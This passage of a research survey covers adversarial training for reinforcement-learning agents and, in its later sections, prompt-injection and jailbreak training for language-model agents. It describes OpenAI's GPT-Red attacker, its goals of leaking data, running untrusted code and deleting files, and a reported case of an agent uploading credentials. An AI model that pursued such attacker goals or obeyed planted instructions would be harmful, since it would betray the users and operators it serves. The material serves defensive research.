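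In tests, the method did well against attackers closer to its assumptions. Under PA-AD, an attack that learns to minimise reward over a whole episode, the more elaborate version kept a reward of 4,931 on a walking robot, against 3,864 for regret-based training. Belaire and colleagues also tested an attack that maximises the change in the victim's action probabilities, which almost exactly fits the simpler belief. The results support the method as a defence against reward loss, but they don't show how it would do against an attacker with its own target behaviour.

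The 2026 paper that corrected SA-PPO's constant treats robustness as a constraint on the policy. The defender sets a limit on how much reward an attack may remove, for example 20% of current reward. Training then raises λ when the estimated loss of reward exceeds that limit and lowers it when the loss is below the limit. Earlier methods kept λ fixed, usually after trying several values.

On Walker, learning the weight raised uniform smoothing's worst result against the 2,328 attackers described earlier from 401 to 3,866, while clean reward fell only from 6,129 to 5,763. On Hopper, it slightly lowered the worst result, from 1,129 to 1,074. Andam and colleagues also found that adding smoothing to WocaR raised its worst result on Walker from 185 to 4,444. Smoothing, which needs no objective, therefore accounted for most of the combined method's robustness, even against attackers who minimised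 reward.

The smoothing penalty in this approach assumes no objective. The versions that build on RADIAL and WocaR do assume one, because they use the victim's reward to determine which actions are bad. The limit also assumes one, because Andam and colleagues set it as a fraction of the victim's reward. A limit of 20% would allow the shopkeeper's detour on every trip, since the detour reduces that reward by about 6%.

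A defender could instead apply the same procedure to the attacker's gain. Suppose the company accepts a rise in normalised return of at most 0.1 of the maximum reward for any attacker. By the bound above, the discounted sum of divergences must stay below 0.1² / 2 = 0.005, and training can raise or lower λ until it does. This would set λ without testing against a known attacker. Andam and colleagues did not test such a limit, and on a task like drawer-close, the victim might have to give up much of its own task to meet it.

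## Training against a set of possible objectives

If the delivery company doesn't know what an attacker will want, it can train against a list of possible objectives, such as collisions, late parcels and detours past particular addresses. This assumes more about the attacker than smoothing does, but less than training against the true objective.

### One named target

The shortest list has one entry. Even then, the company needs a reward function for the unwanted behaviour, which may be hard to write. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, learn one from comparisons. Someone looks at two short recordings and picks the one closer to the target behaviour. A network r̂ learns to give the preferred recordings more reward, using this formula for the probability of picking the first:

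e^(total r̂ of first) / (e^(total r̂ of first) + e^(total r̂ of second))

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give the first recording a 73% chance of being preferred. An "intention policy" then learns to maximise r̂, and an adversary learns to falsify observations so that the victim's action probabilities match the intention policy's. The defender therefore only has to recognise the behaviour without defining it, but may have to do so thousands of times. Bai and colleagues used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task, all made by a program that knew the target task's true reward.

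The attack made robot arms do the opposite of their trained task in 77.5% to 99% of episodes. Bai and colleagues also used it for defence in two ways. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the victim and training this adversary. RAT-WocaR estimates the intention policy's reward and trains the victim to keep that reward low, without training an adversary. The table gives the victim's reward on its own task while the RAT adversary attacks it.

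| Victim's task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door-lock | 469 | 491 | 874 | 774 |
| door-unlock | 393 | 398 | 477 | 525 |
| faucet-open | 610 | 438 | 442 | 1,223 |
| faucet-close | 1,362 | 661 | 1,048 | 1,369 |

Training with the target behaviour helped on the door tasks, but on the faucet tasks RAT-ATLA did worse than ATLA, whose training adversary only tried to lower the victim's reward. Knowing the target was evidently not enough to make the training work. The figures measure only the victim's reward, so they don't show how often the attacker still got the behaviour it wanted.

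Bai and colleagues tested the same victims against two other attack algorithms, SA-RL and PA-AD, but they report no test in which the attacker pursued a target behaviour that training had not covered. A company that trained a policy this way to resist detours past one shop would have no evidence about whether it resists detours past another.

A defender who can describe the attacker's plan may prefer to write the reward by hand. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, the simulated intruder earns reward in stages, first for flooding at least three machines as a distraction, then for breaking into one server after another, and finally for disrupting the critical service. An intruder trained on this staged reward disrupted the service in 63% of time steps, compared with 15% for one trained on the benchmark's standard reward,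 which consists of the defender's penalties. Both rewards have the same final goal, but the staged one also guides the search through the intermediate steps.

The researchers then retrained the network's defender against this intruder and two older, scripted ones. Disruption fell from 63% to zero, though the defender scored slightly worse against the older intruders. They tested it on the same three intruders, so these results also apply only to attackers the defender had trained against.

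### Sorting attackers by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, consider a team of agents in which an attacker takes over one member after training. The others know neither which member it is nor what it wants. Kazari and Dán give three reasons why training against the worst case may serve such a team badly:

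- An attacker with another aim behaves differently from the worst case, so the best reply to the worst case may be a poor reply to this attacker.
- The search for the worst case can get stuck at an attack that is merely bad.
- A team that only ever meets variations of one adversary may overfit to it, and then fall below even the minimum reward that worst-case training is supposed to guarantee.

Listing every possible objective is hopeless, so they sort attackers by severity. Let V_max be the reward of an ordinary trained team without an attack, V_min its reward under the most damaging attack on that member, and V its reward under the attack in question. Then

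severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

If the team earns 90 without an attack and 10 at worst, an attack that leaves it with 75 has severity 15/80, or about 0.19. Kazari and Dán divide the severity scale into four equal bands and train one adversary for each. Each adversary does as much damage as it can to the team currently in training, but its damage to the ordinary team must stay within its band. The team trains against all four adversaries with equal prior probability. A second network estimates from each agent's observations which kind of attacker is present, and the agent's policy takes that estimate as input.

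Kazari and Dán prove a lower bound on how much two attacks of very different severity must differ in behaviour, so the bands guarantee some variety. They also prove that a policy trained for band k of K falls short of the best reply to any attacker in that band by at most k/K × (V_max − V_min). With the numbers above, this bound is 20 points in the lowest band and 80 in the highest, whereas worst-case training without bands has a bound of 80 for every attacker. They assume that agents see the full state and that the policy was trained for the right band, so the deployed team's performance also depends on how well it identifies the attacker.

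The next table gives win rates in a StarCraft II battle with five agents, against three attackers that none of the methods had trained against. EIR-MAPPO trains against a worst-case adversary and also estimates which teammates are compromised. RAP trains against a population of adversaries. BATPAL is Kazari and Dán's own method. The last column gives the win rates of a defender that knew the attacker and trained against it.

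| Attacker's aim | Ordinary training | EIR-MAPPO | RAP | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the team's reward | 0% | 35% | 20% | 72% | 75% |
| The same, but look normal | 10% | 27% | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| The same, with more weight on looking normal | 38% | 56% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| No attack | 96% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

The last column is the kind of comparison that Yamabe and colleagues' experiments lack. Here, knowing the attacker in advance would have added between 3 and 31 percentage points to BATPAL's win rate. (That defender had the attacker's actual policy to train against, which is more than its objective.)

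These results support the second and third reasons more strongly than the first. The worst-case method won only 35% of games even against the attacker with the same aim as its training adversary, so mismatched aims cannot fully explain the results. All three attackers also aim to lower the team's reward, though two of them accept doing less damage to avoid detection, so none resembles the shopkeeper.

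BATPAL would put the shopkeeper in the lowest band, since the detour lowers the victim's reward by only 5 points. The adversary for that band is whichever mild attack hurts the team most, and it might have nothing to do with detours. Severity bands vary how much damage the training adversary does, but they still measure damage by the victim's reward.

When the estimate of the attacker was removed from the method, the win rate against the first attacker fell from 72% to 33%. Replacing the estimate with the attacker's true band was no better than removing it, at 34%. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the band describing how severe an attack is rather than what the attacker is doing.

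They also trained a team against four ready-made adversaries that balanced damage and concealment differently. This team won 42% of games against the first attacker and 14% against the second. They conclude that variety alone is not enough. But unlike the banded adversaries, the ready-made ones stayed fixed while the team learned, which may explain part of the gap.

### Keeping several policies after release

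A single policy has to compromise between attackers. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead train several policies before deployment and let the victim choose one at the start of each episode. The policies are frozen, but the victim can switch between them from one episode to the next, so an attacker can no longer treat the victim as a fixed part of its environment.

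The collection should contain no dominated policies. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others earns at least as much against every attacker. Training starts with one policy. Each round searches for a new policy and an attacker for which the new policy beats the best existing one by the widest margin, then adds the new policy to the collection. The attacker only has to expose a situation that the current collection handles badly, even if other attackers would do more damage.

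After release, the victim uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options when it sees only the result of the option it chose:

1. Pick a policy at random, with equal probabilities at first.
2. Run an episode and record the reward.
3. Divide that reward by the probability of having picked this policy, and add the result to the policy's running total. A reward of 60 from a policy picked with probability 0.2 counts as 300, which makes up for the episodes in which the victim tried something else.
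4. Raise the probabilities of policies with high totals, and return to step 1.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the gap between the reward the victim collected and the reward of the best single policy against the same sequence of attacks. (Regret-based training in the previous section used the word for the gap between attacked and unattacked reward.) With n policies and T episodes, the average regret per episode is at most

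2H × √(n ln n / T) + the collection's own shortfall

where H is the largest possible reward in an episode, and the shortfall is how far the best policy in the collection can fall behind the best policy of all. For five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 0.2H, or 20% of the maximum reward. Getting it down to 5% takes almost 13,000 episodes.

The collection may also have to be very large. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any collection with a shortfall below a quarter must contain at least 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20-step episodes, that is over a million policies.

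Their robots needed far fewer policies: five were enough in the main experiments, and three beat earlier methods. On Walker, the collection earned a reward of 5,803 under PA-AD, the strongest attack in the test, compared with 2,722 for WocaR. Without an attack, it earned 6,319, compared with WocaR's 4,156. On HalfCheetah, the gap under PA-AD was smaller, at 4,411 to 4,269, and WocaR did better under the SA-RL attack. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods.

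The victim found its best policy within 800 episodes. The reported rewards are averages over 50 episodes, so they were presumably measured after the victim had chosen its policy. Performing badly for 800 episodes is less of a problem for a simulated robot than for a delivery vehicle.

The attackers in these tests differ in strength and timing, but all the learned ones try to lower the victim's reward. The definition of a dominated policy covers every attacker, including the shopkeeper, because it compares policies against every possible way of falsifying observations. But both the definition and Exp3 compare policies by the victim's reward, so the victim can learn little from the shopkeeper's detours.

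### A growing population of attackers

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces GRAD, a method in which the set of attackers grows during training. GRAD keeps a population of victims and a population of attackers. In each round, it works out how often each side should use each member of its population so that neither side gains by changing its mixture. It then trains a new victim against attackers drawn from the attacker mixture and a new attacker against victims drawn from the victim mixture, and adds both to the populations. Old attackers stay in the population, so forgetting how to deal with them would hurt the victim's performance.

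Liang and colleagues designed GRAD for attacks that change gradually, as wind does. The error the attacker adds to an observation is limited to the usual ε, and it can change by only about ε/5 from one step to the next. If a position reading may be off by 2 metres, the error can change by about 0.4 metres a step, so it cannot jump from 2 metres ahead to 2 metres behind in one step. Against attackers trained from scratch on each finished victim, GRAD earned 45% more reward on average than the strongest earlier method. One of the earlier methods had also trained with gradually changing attacks, so GRAD's advantage does not come only from having the right perturbation set.

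GRAD gives every attacker in the population the negative of the victim's reward, so the attackers learn different ways of pursuing one objective. A defender could give each new attacker a different reward, such as one for collisions and another for detours, and the procedure would still run. But Liang and colleagues' convergence proof would no longer apply, because it covers only zero-sum games with a fixed episode length and a finite number of actions.

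### Three rules for combining candidates

The defender must also decide how much each candidate on its list counts. Published methods use different rules for this, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the list. Suppose the company has trained three policies and expects one of two attackers. The table gives each policy's average loss per trip under each attacker's best attack. The company set these losses itself and counts a hijacked route as a real harm.

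| | Attacker wants collisions | Attacker wants detours |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 4 |
| Policy B | 2 | 9 |
| Policy C | 8 | 1 |

Under the **worst-case rule**, the company compares the largest loss in each row and picks A, whose largest loss, 4, is the smallest. This rule needs no probabilities, but one extreme candidate attacker can decide the choice, however unlikely that attacker is. For example, adding an attacker against whom A loses 10, B loses 9 and C loses 12 would make the company switch to B.

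**Average under a prior.** If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker wants collisions, the average losses are 4 for A, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 for B and 6.6 for C, so it picks B. The choice depends on this probability, which nobody can measure before release. The rule picks B above about 71%, A between 43% and 71%, and C below 43%. An attacker who knows the prior can also choose the objective that the company thought unlikely, and B then loses 9 on every trip.

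**Adaptation in use.** The company releases all three policies and learns which to use. It ends up with B if the attacker wants collisions and with C, which neither of the other rules selected, if the attacker wants detours. The eventual loss is 2 or 1 per trip, respectively, which is lower than any fixed policy can achieve against both attackers, but the loss is higher during learning. If the vehicle uses each policy equally often for the first 800 trips, it loses about 4.7 per trip, compared with 4 for A. Against the detour attacker, it then needs about 180 more trips with C to make up the difference.

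Adaptation works well for frequent, minor harms such as detours, but poorly for collisions, because collisions must happen before the vehicle can learn from them. Adaptation also requires each trip's score to reflect the harm.

Kazari and Dán combine all three rules by taking the worst case within each band, averaging over the bands and adapting during the episode. GRAD uses the worst-case rule, and Liu and colleagues' collection relies on adaptation.

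The rules help with an unlisted objective only if it resembles a listed one. The same limit applies when developers of language-model agents sample goals for their simulated attackers. Only a test with an objective withheld from training can show how far the protection extends.

### Learning the attacker's parameters

Sometimes the defender knows the form of the attack but not the value of one parameter. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) analyze such a case in detail in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. Unlike the other attackers in this section, theirs corrupts the rewards used in training, but the same reasoning applies to any attack with a known form.

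The attacker has a target policy and makes the smallest change to the reward function that lets this policy outperform every policy that differs from it in one state by a margin ε. The defender knows this method but not ε.

Suppose a vehicle can take a direct route, whose true value is 0.9, or a detour, whose true value is 0.5. An attacker who wants the detour to win by 0.2 changes the values to 0.6 and 0.8, since splitting the change equally keeps it smallest. A company that trusts these numbers takes the detour and earns 0.5. A company that assumes the attacker used a margin of ε = 0.2 can infer that the direct route's value was lowered and the detour's raised by the same amount, so the true values are 0.6 + x and 0.8 − x for some x ≥ 0. Choosing between the routes by a coin toss earns 0.7 on average for every such x, and no other policy has a better worst case.

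If the company assumes ε = 0.1, it wrongly concludes that the numbers are genuine and takes the detour. The detour already leads by 0.2 in the numbers it sees, so an attacker who wanted a lead of only 0.1 would have had no reason to change anything. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* proposes using an upper bound on ε, because a value that is too low typically leaves no information about the true reward. A bound that is too high keeps the true reward among the candidates but can add others, which makes the defence less precise.

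Nika and colleagues let the defender learn which value of ε to assume. In each round, the attacker corrupts a new reward function, and the defender picks one of 20 values of ε, from 0 to 0.95, and computes the corresponding policy. The defender then sees how much reward that policy received under the true reward function and uses Exp3 to update its choice. In the example, the policy receives a reward of 0.5 when the defender assumes ε = 0.1 and 0.7 when it assumes ε = 0.2, so the defender gradually moves to 0.2.

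The attacker adapts too, and after each round it sees how the defender is choosing. Even so, the defender's total regret against the best fixed value grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret shrinks towards zero.

Knowing the form of the attack makes this learning feasible. In a navigation task with nine states and two actions per state, a learner that ignored the form had 512 policies to choose from, and its regret began to level off only very late in a run of 10,000 rounds. A defender that knew the form had 20 values to compare, and its regret leveled off much sooner. The regret of a defender that always assumed a value of 0.5 kept growing. When the defender could also see the true rewards and the attacker's probabilities after every round, a second algorithm's regret leveled off in under 100 rounds.

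The delivery company could do something similar if it knew that someone was paying for detours but not to which address. The unknown address would take the place of ε. The company would also need to find out afterwards what each trip was really worth, as Nika and colleagues' defender does.

### Misleading a defender who learns

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can act as if it had a different objective. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) illustrates this with a ranger who patrols two areas and a poacher who is equally likely to be type A or type B. The ranger's best plan is to split patrols 3/4 to 1/4 against type A and equally against type B. A type-A poacher who behaves exactly like type B faces the equal split and gets a payoff of 1, which is more than it would get by behaving honestly.

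Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that an attacker can always compute false preferences that deceive a learning defender optimally or nearly so, in several versions of the learning process. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, find that such deception normally drives the defender to its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender then gains nothing from learning, because it could have computed that strategy without observing the attacker.

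The guarantees for Exp3 do not rule this out. Suppose the company adapts among policies A, B and C, and an attacker who wants detours spends the first 800 trips causing collisions. The company settles on B, whose total loss over those trips is 1,600 lower than A's. When the attacker switches to detours, B loses 9 per trip and A loses 4, so their totals become equal after 320 more trips. Each policy would then have lost 4,480 in total, so a company that had used B throughout would have no regret, despite 320 successful detours. Regret compares the defender with a fixed policy facing the same attacks, so it does not count attacks that a different policy would not have provoked.

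Deception also has a disadvantage for the attacker, which in this case spent 800 trips on collisions it did not want. It is worthwhile only for an attacker that expects to remain active for a long time and can wait.

To counter deception, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a rule for how it will respond to each thing it might learn. The defender can choose the rule so that the attacker gains less by pretending to be another type. They give an efficient algorithm for finding the best rule when the attacker's possible preferences form a known, finite list, and a heuristic for when they do not. In their experiments, the defender did significantly better with these rules than when it ignored the possibility of deception.

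## Language-model agents: developers who write the attacker's goals

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files as text, alongside its user's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text to make the agent do what the attacker wants.

Suppose the delivery company also runs an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent can search the mailbox, open files, run commands and send replies. A prompt injection falsifies one of the agent's observations, but the perturbation set is far larger than the one for a position reading that can be off by 2 metres, because it contains nearly every email that anyone could write. Smoothing can't do much with such a set, because an agent whose actions hardly depend on what an email says cannot answer it. The company therefore needs to train the agent against an adversary, and it has to give that adversary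 a goal.

The company can write plausible attacker goals by going through the agent's tools. If the agent can read customer files and send email, it can leak the files. If it can run commands, it can run a stranger's program or delete a folder. A blackmailer and a rival firm want the customer files for different reasons, but both need the agent to send them out. The company can check in a simulated run whether it did.

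This approach specifies harms instead of motives. It suits agents better than vehicles because an agent almost never has a legitimate reason to, for example, send a customer list to a stranger. It works less well when the harm looks like ordinary work. A supplier who wants the agent to favour its packaging, for instance, only needs the agent to recommend it slightly more favourably.

### GPT-Red's threat model

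The largest published case comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., July 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections and then used it to harden a production model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

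Papers on language models usually call the model under attack the "defender". Here it remains the victim, and OpenAI is the defender.

Each attack may change a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a small set of unprivileged files. It may not change privileged material, such as a user's file of standing instructions for the agent. GPT-Red receives a goal and usually the user's latest message and the original text of the response or file it will alter. It can test drafts on the victim a limited number of times. Afterwards it sometimes receives a full record of the victim's actions, often with the probabilities the victim assigned to its words. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but by the definitions used for control policies it is grey-box access.

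A mix of ordinary code and language models checks each attack, for example its length or whether it matches the format that the tool normally returns. An attack that fails earns no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could learn to win by editing parts of the run that no outsider could reach.

The attacker's goals on OpenAI's list depend on the user's task and the tools available. The main categories are leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and taking destructive actions such as deleting a directory. Published examples also include inserting a fraudulent payment instruction into a document and getting the agent to recommend a weaker account setting. The agent can make that recommendation in text alone, so the list covers more than forbidden tool calls.

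### The self-play loop

GPT-Red and a collection of victims learn together. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, its starting files and one of the victims. The task might be to answer a customer's question about a late parcel.
2. It picks the place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and assigns a goal, such as sending the customer list to an outside address.
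3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the victim and revises it. When it is satisfied, it submits a final version, and the program discards the practice runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and gives a reward of 0 if it isn't.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the victim carry on from that point.
6. It scores both sides. GPT-Red earns reward if the victim carried out the assigned goal. The victim earns reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
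7. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not opposites. If the victim stops working when it sees a suspicious email, GPT-Red fails, but so does the victim, because the customer still has no answer. The victim can also complete its task even though the attack succeeds. In one published example, an older model uploaded a file of login credentials and then answered the user's accounting question correctly. An adversary trained only to lower the task score would have received no reward for that attack, and would receive almost none for the shopkeeper's detour.

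In preliminary runs with a single victim, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against a frozen victim also produced one that did well against that model and worse against others. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many victims, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. When they trained an early version against nine frozen victims and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks did not always work.

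GRAD and BATPAL, from the previous section, get their variety from a population of attackers. Here there is only one attacker. Its methods vary because it faces a population of victims, and its goals vary because they come from a list the developers wrote.

The list of goals alone would not have been enough. In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues compared three training adversaries: a fixed, prompted language model, the same model given practice runs against the victim, and an attacker trained by self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust victim and did so fastest.

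### Do the written goals transfer?

GPT-5.6 was not among GPT-Red's original opponents. OpenAI generated attacks with the finished GPT-Red and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training, then ran several tests with material it had held back. The table shows what OpenAI withheld for each test on indirect injection.

| Test | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | New goals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | the wording of these attacks | no, the same pool | victim resists more than 50%, up to 89% |
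| One dataset from each domain | its tasks and scenarios | not stated | same range |
| Agentic coding | the whole domain | not stated | same range |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios of a 2025 public competition | scenarios and goals | yes | under 4% of attacks succeed |
| Human attacks from that competition | scenarios, goals and human authors | yes | no attack succeeds |

For the first test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They split the attacks by strength and not by goal, so this tests the model on new wordings. The next two tests change the setting. An agent that edits software has different tools from one that reads a calendar, so its attackers may have different goals, but an attacker can try to steal data in either setting.

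Only the last two tests clearly withhold goals. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), states that the competition's scenarios and goals differ from those GPT-Red trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of those scenarios, compared with 13% for the original human contestants.

At first sight, new goals seem easier to resist than new wordings, but the percentages are not comparable. The tests in the upper rows use attacks that had already proved successful against some model, whereas the competition exercise counts every attempt GPT-Red makes, including the bad ones. The human result needs a similar caution. People wrote those attacks against earlier models and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. (One attack did count as a success at first, but a human check found a grading error.)

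A new goal may also involve a familiar kind of harm. If training covers stealing a customer list and the test involves stealing a password file, the goal is new but the lesson is nearly the same. Still, an attack success rate below 4% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than how to recognise particular goals. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because GPT-Red ran the exercise and also produced attacks used to train GPT-5.6. The human attacks come from unfamiliar authors but cannot adapt to GPT-5.6. Neither test combines new goals with an unfamiliar attacker who adapts.

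A plausible reason for the transfer is that OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the developer or user outrank anything that arrives through a tool. A victim can apply that rule without working out what the attacker wants. In several published examples, GPT-5.6 identifies the planted text as an injection in its reasoning and continues, whether the goal was to steal data or to alter a document. Vehicles have nothing similar, because a false position reading looks the same as a true one.

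If this explanation is right, the protection should be weakest against attackers who give the agent no instructions. A supplier could plant a fake favorable review, and an agent that obeys only its user might still believe it. The published tests do not measure such attacks separately.

They also don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Earlier GPT-5 models had trained against weaker versions of it, and successive models differ in many other ways. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would measure their effect, but OpenAI reports no such version.

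### Newer models

In August, OpenAI added more detailed figures to the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which covers the model's three versions, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

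OpenAI continued the same kind of training with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An outside test found a smaller gain. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. The difference in measures explains little of why this gain is smaller. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement.

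Part of Astra's eighteenfold gain may therefore be specific to GPT-Red, which supplied both the training method and the internal test. Gray Swan's selection may also favour unusually strong attacks. But OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement in the outside test. Although the attackers in that test came from outside OpenAI, their goals were data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments, which largely match OpenAI's own categories.

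The 15-attempt figure is often more relevant to users, because an attacker can easily send more emails and only one has to succeed to leak a customer list.

Robustness can also decline between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse, so this decline is related to prompt injection but doesn't measure it.

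### Scoring by a goal without showing it

A developer can put the attacker's written goal in three places during training: the attacker's instructions, the score, and the text the victim reads. Most confusion about whether the victim "knows" the goal comes from failing to distinguish the score from the text the victim reads.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, keep them clearly apart in a method for training a jailbreak attacker and its victim together. The attacker receives a harmful objective o and writes a prompt x. The victim reads only x and writes a response y. A separate language model acts as judge and gives the response a score A(y, o) between 0 and 1 for how fully it satisfies the objective. The attacker's main reward is A(y, o), and the victim's is

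1 − A(y, o)

The objective affects the victim's reward but is not in its input. Suppose four attacks with the same objective lead to responses that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The victim's rewards are then 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.7. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with this average, so it makes the first response less likely and the others more likely. The victim learns only that one way of answering that kind of prompt earned a low reward.

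The victim receives a prompt with no label attached, both in training and after release. A victim that saw o during training could learn to rely on comparing each request with o, which it could not do after release because nobody would supply o. Kazari and Dán's agents did take such information as an input, and they needed a second network to supply it.

Training still depends on the attacker's goal even when the victim can't see it, because the judge checks for the assigned objective. If an attack meant to leak the customer list instead persuades the email agent to insult a customer, a score for leaks alone does not change, and training does nothing to discourage the insult. The developer's list of goals therefore determines which failures the victim learns to avoid. This is a stronger assumption than smoothing makes, but it is legitimate because the developer wrote the list.

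GPT-Red's training makes the same separation, but its victims must also finish the user's original task while resisting the injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues' victim gets full reward for refusing a harmful request. That reward alone would favour a model that refuses everything, so they also include harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. The requirements differ because an agent that reads a poisoned email still has an honest user's task to complete, whereas a request for help with a crime involves no legitimate task.

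Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker's prompts became less varied during training, and two recent remedies did not fix this. They warn that the loss of variety may leave the victim less robust to unfamiliar attacks. A developer can write many goals and still train the victim against only a few ways of pursuing them.

### Attackers who do more than negate the victim's reward

With 1 − A as the victim's reward, the main scores of attacker and victim are exact opposites. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025) that this setup is wrong if the victim's reward also covers the quality of its answers. An attacker rewarded for the victim's losses can then win by making the victim produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This is too easy and teaches the victim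 little about harmful requests.

Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a goal of its own. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The victim should respond to harmful requests by steering towards safe, related information, and should help with harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the victim complies with a harmful request or holds back on a harmless one. It therefore has no reason to write gibberish, which wouldn't make the victim mistake one kind of request for the other.

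The judge compares two responses at a time. It sees the original request, while the victim sees only the rewritten request, so the judge is again scoring responses by a goal that the victim isn't shown.

The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. Self-RedTeam is an earlier zero-sum method in which one network plays both attacker and victim.

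| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| AdvGame, with GRPO and a numerical score for each response | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| AdvGame, with an attacker that does not learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The method in the third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but the attacker's reward is no longer the negative of the victim's, and the attacker and victim have separate networks. The results are better, especially on WildJailbreak, but both changes were made together, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from making the game non-zero-sum. Much of the further improvement came from other choices, such as comparing responses in pairs.

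In the fourth row, which bears more directly on written goals, the attacker learned to produce rewrites in the right format but not to make them more effective. The victim still became much safer, so most of the protection came from the written requests and the judge. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests and so mainly tests new wordings of similar requests. It made little difference on HarmBench, which comes from a different source.

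Paulus and colleagues then ran attacks that adapt to the victim after training. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model. A third, which uses the victim's gradients to find strings that may be unreadable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time. All three used the same harmful requests, so the difference comes from how they searched. The training also reduced compliance with harmless requests. In one test, the Qwen model's compliance rate fell from 100% to 94.4%, and that of a Llama model trained the same way fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

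### When the same words serve two goals

Scoring by a hidden goal works only if the victim's input contains some clue to that goal. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who remove the clues by splitting a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. It models this as a game in which every conversation has an objective that the attacker knows and the victim does not. The victim's loss still depends on whether the complete conversation is harmful under that objective.

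Suppose the last question in such a series is also one that honest users ask. A victim that sees only this question has to treat honest users and attackers alike. Answering an honest user scores 1, completing a harmful project scores −5, and refusing scores 0. If 90% of the people who ask are honest, always answering scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so training favours answering. If only 80% are honest, the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so training favours refusing. The victim's choice therefore depends on how often the developer included the harmful goal in training.

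La Malfa and colleagues prove that such a victim cannot both rule out harm and remain useful to the honest users who ask that question. Remembering earlier questions can help, because they may reveal which project the last one belongs to. But no fixed number of recent messages is always enough, and in the worst case the number of situations the victim must tell apart grows exponentially.

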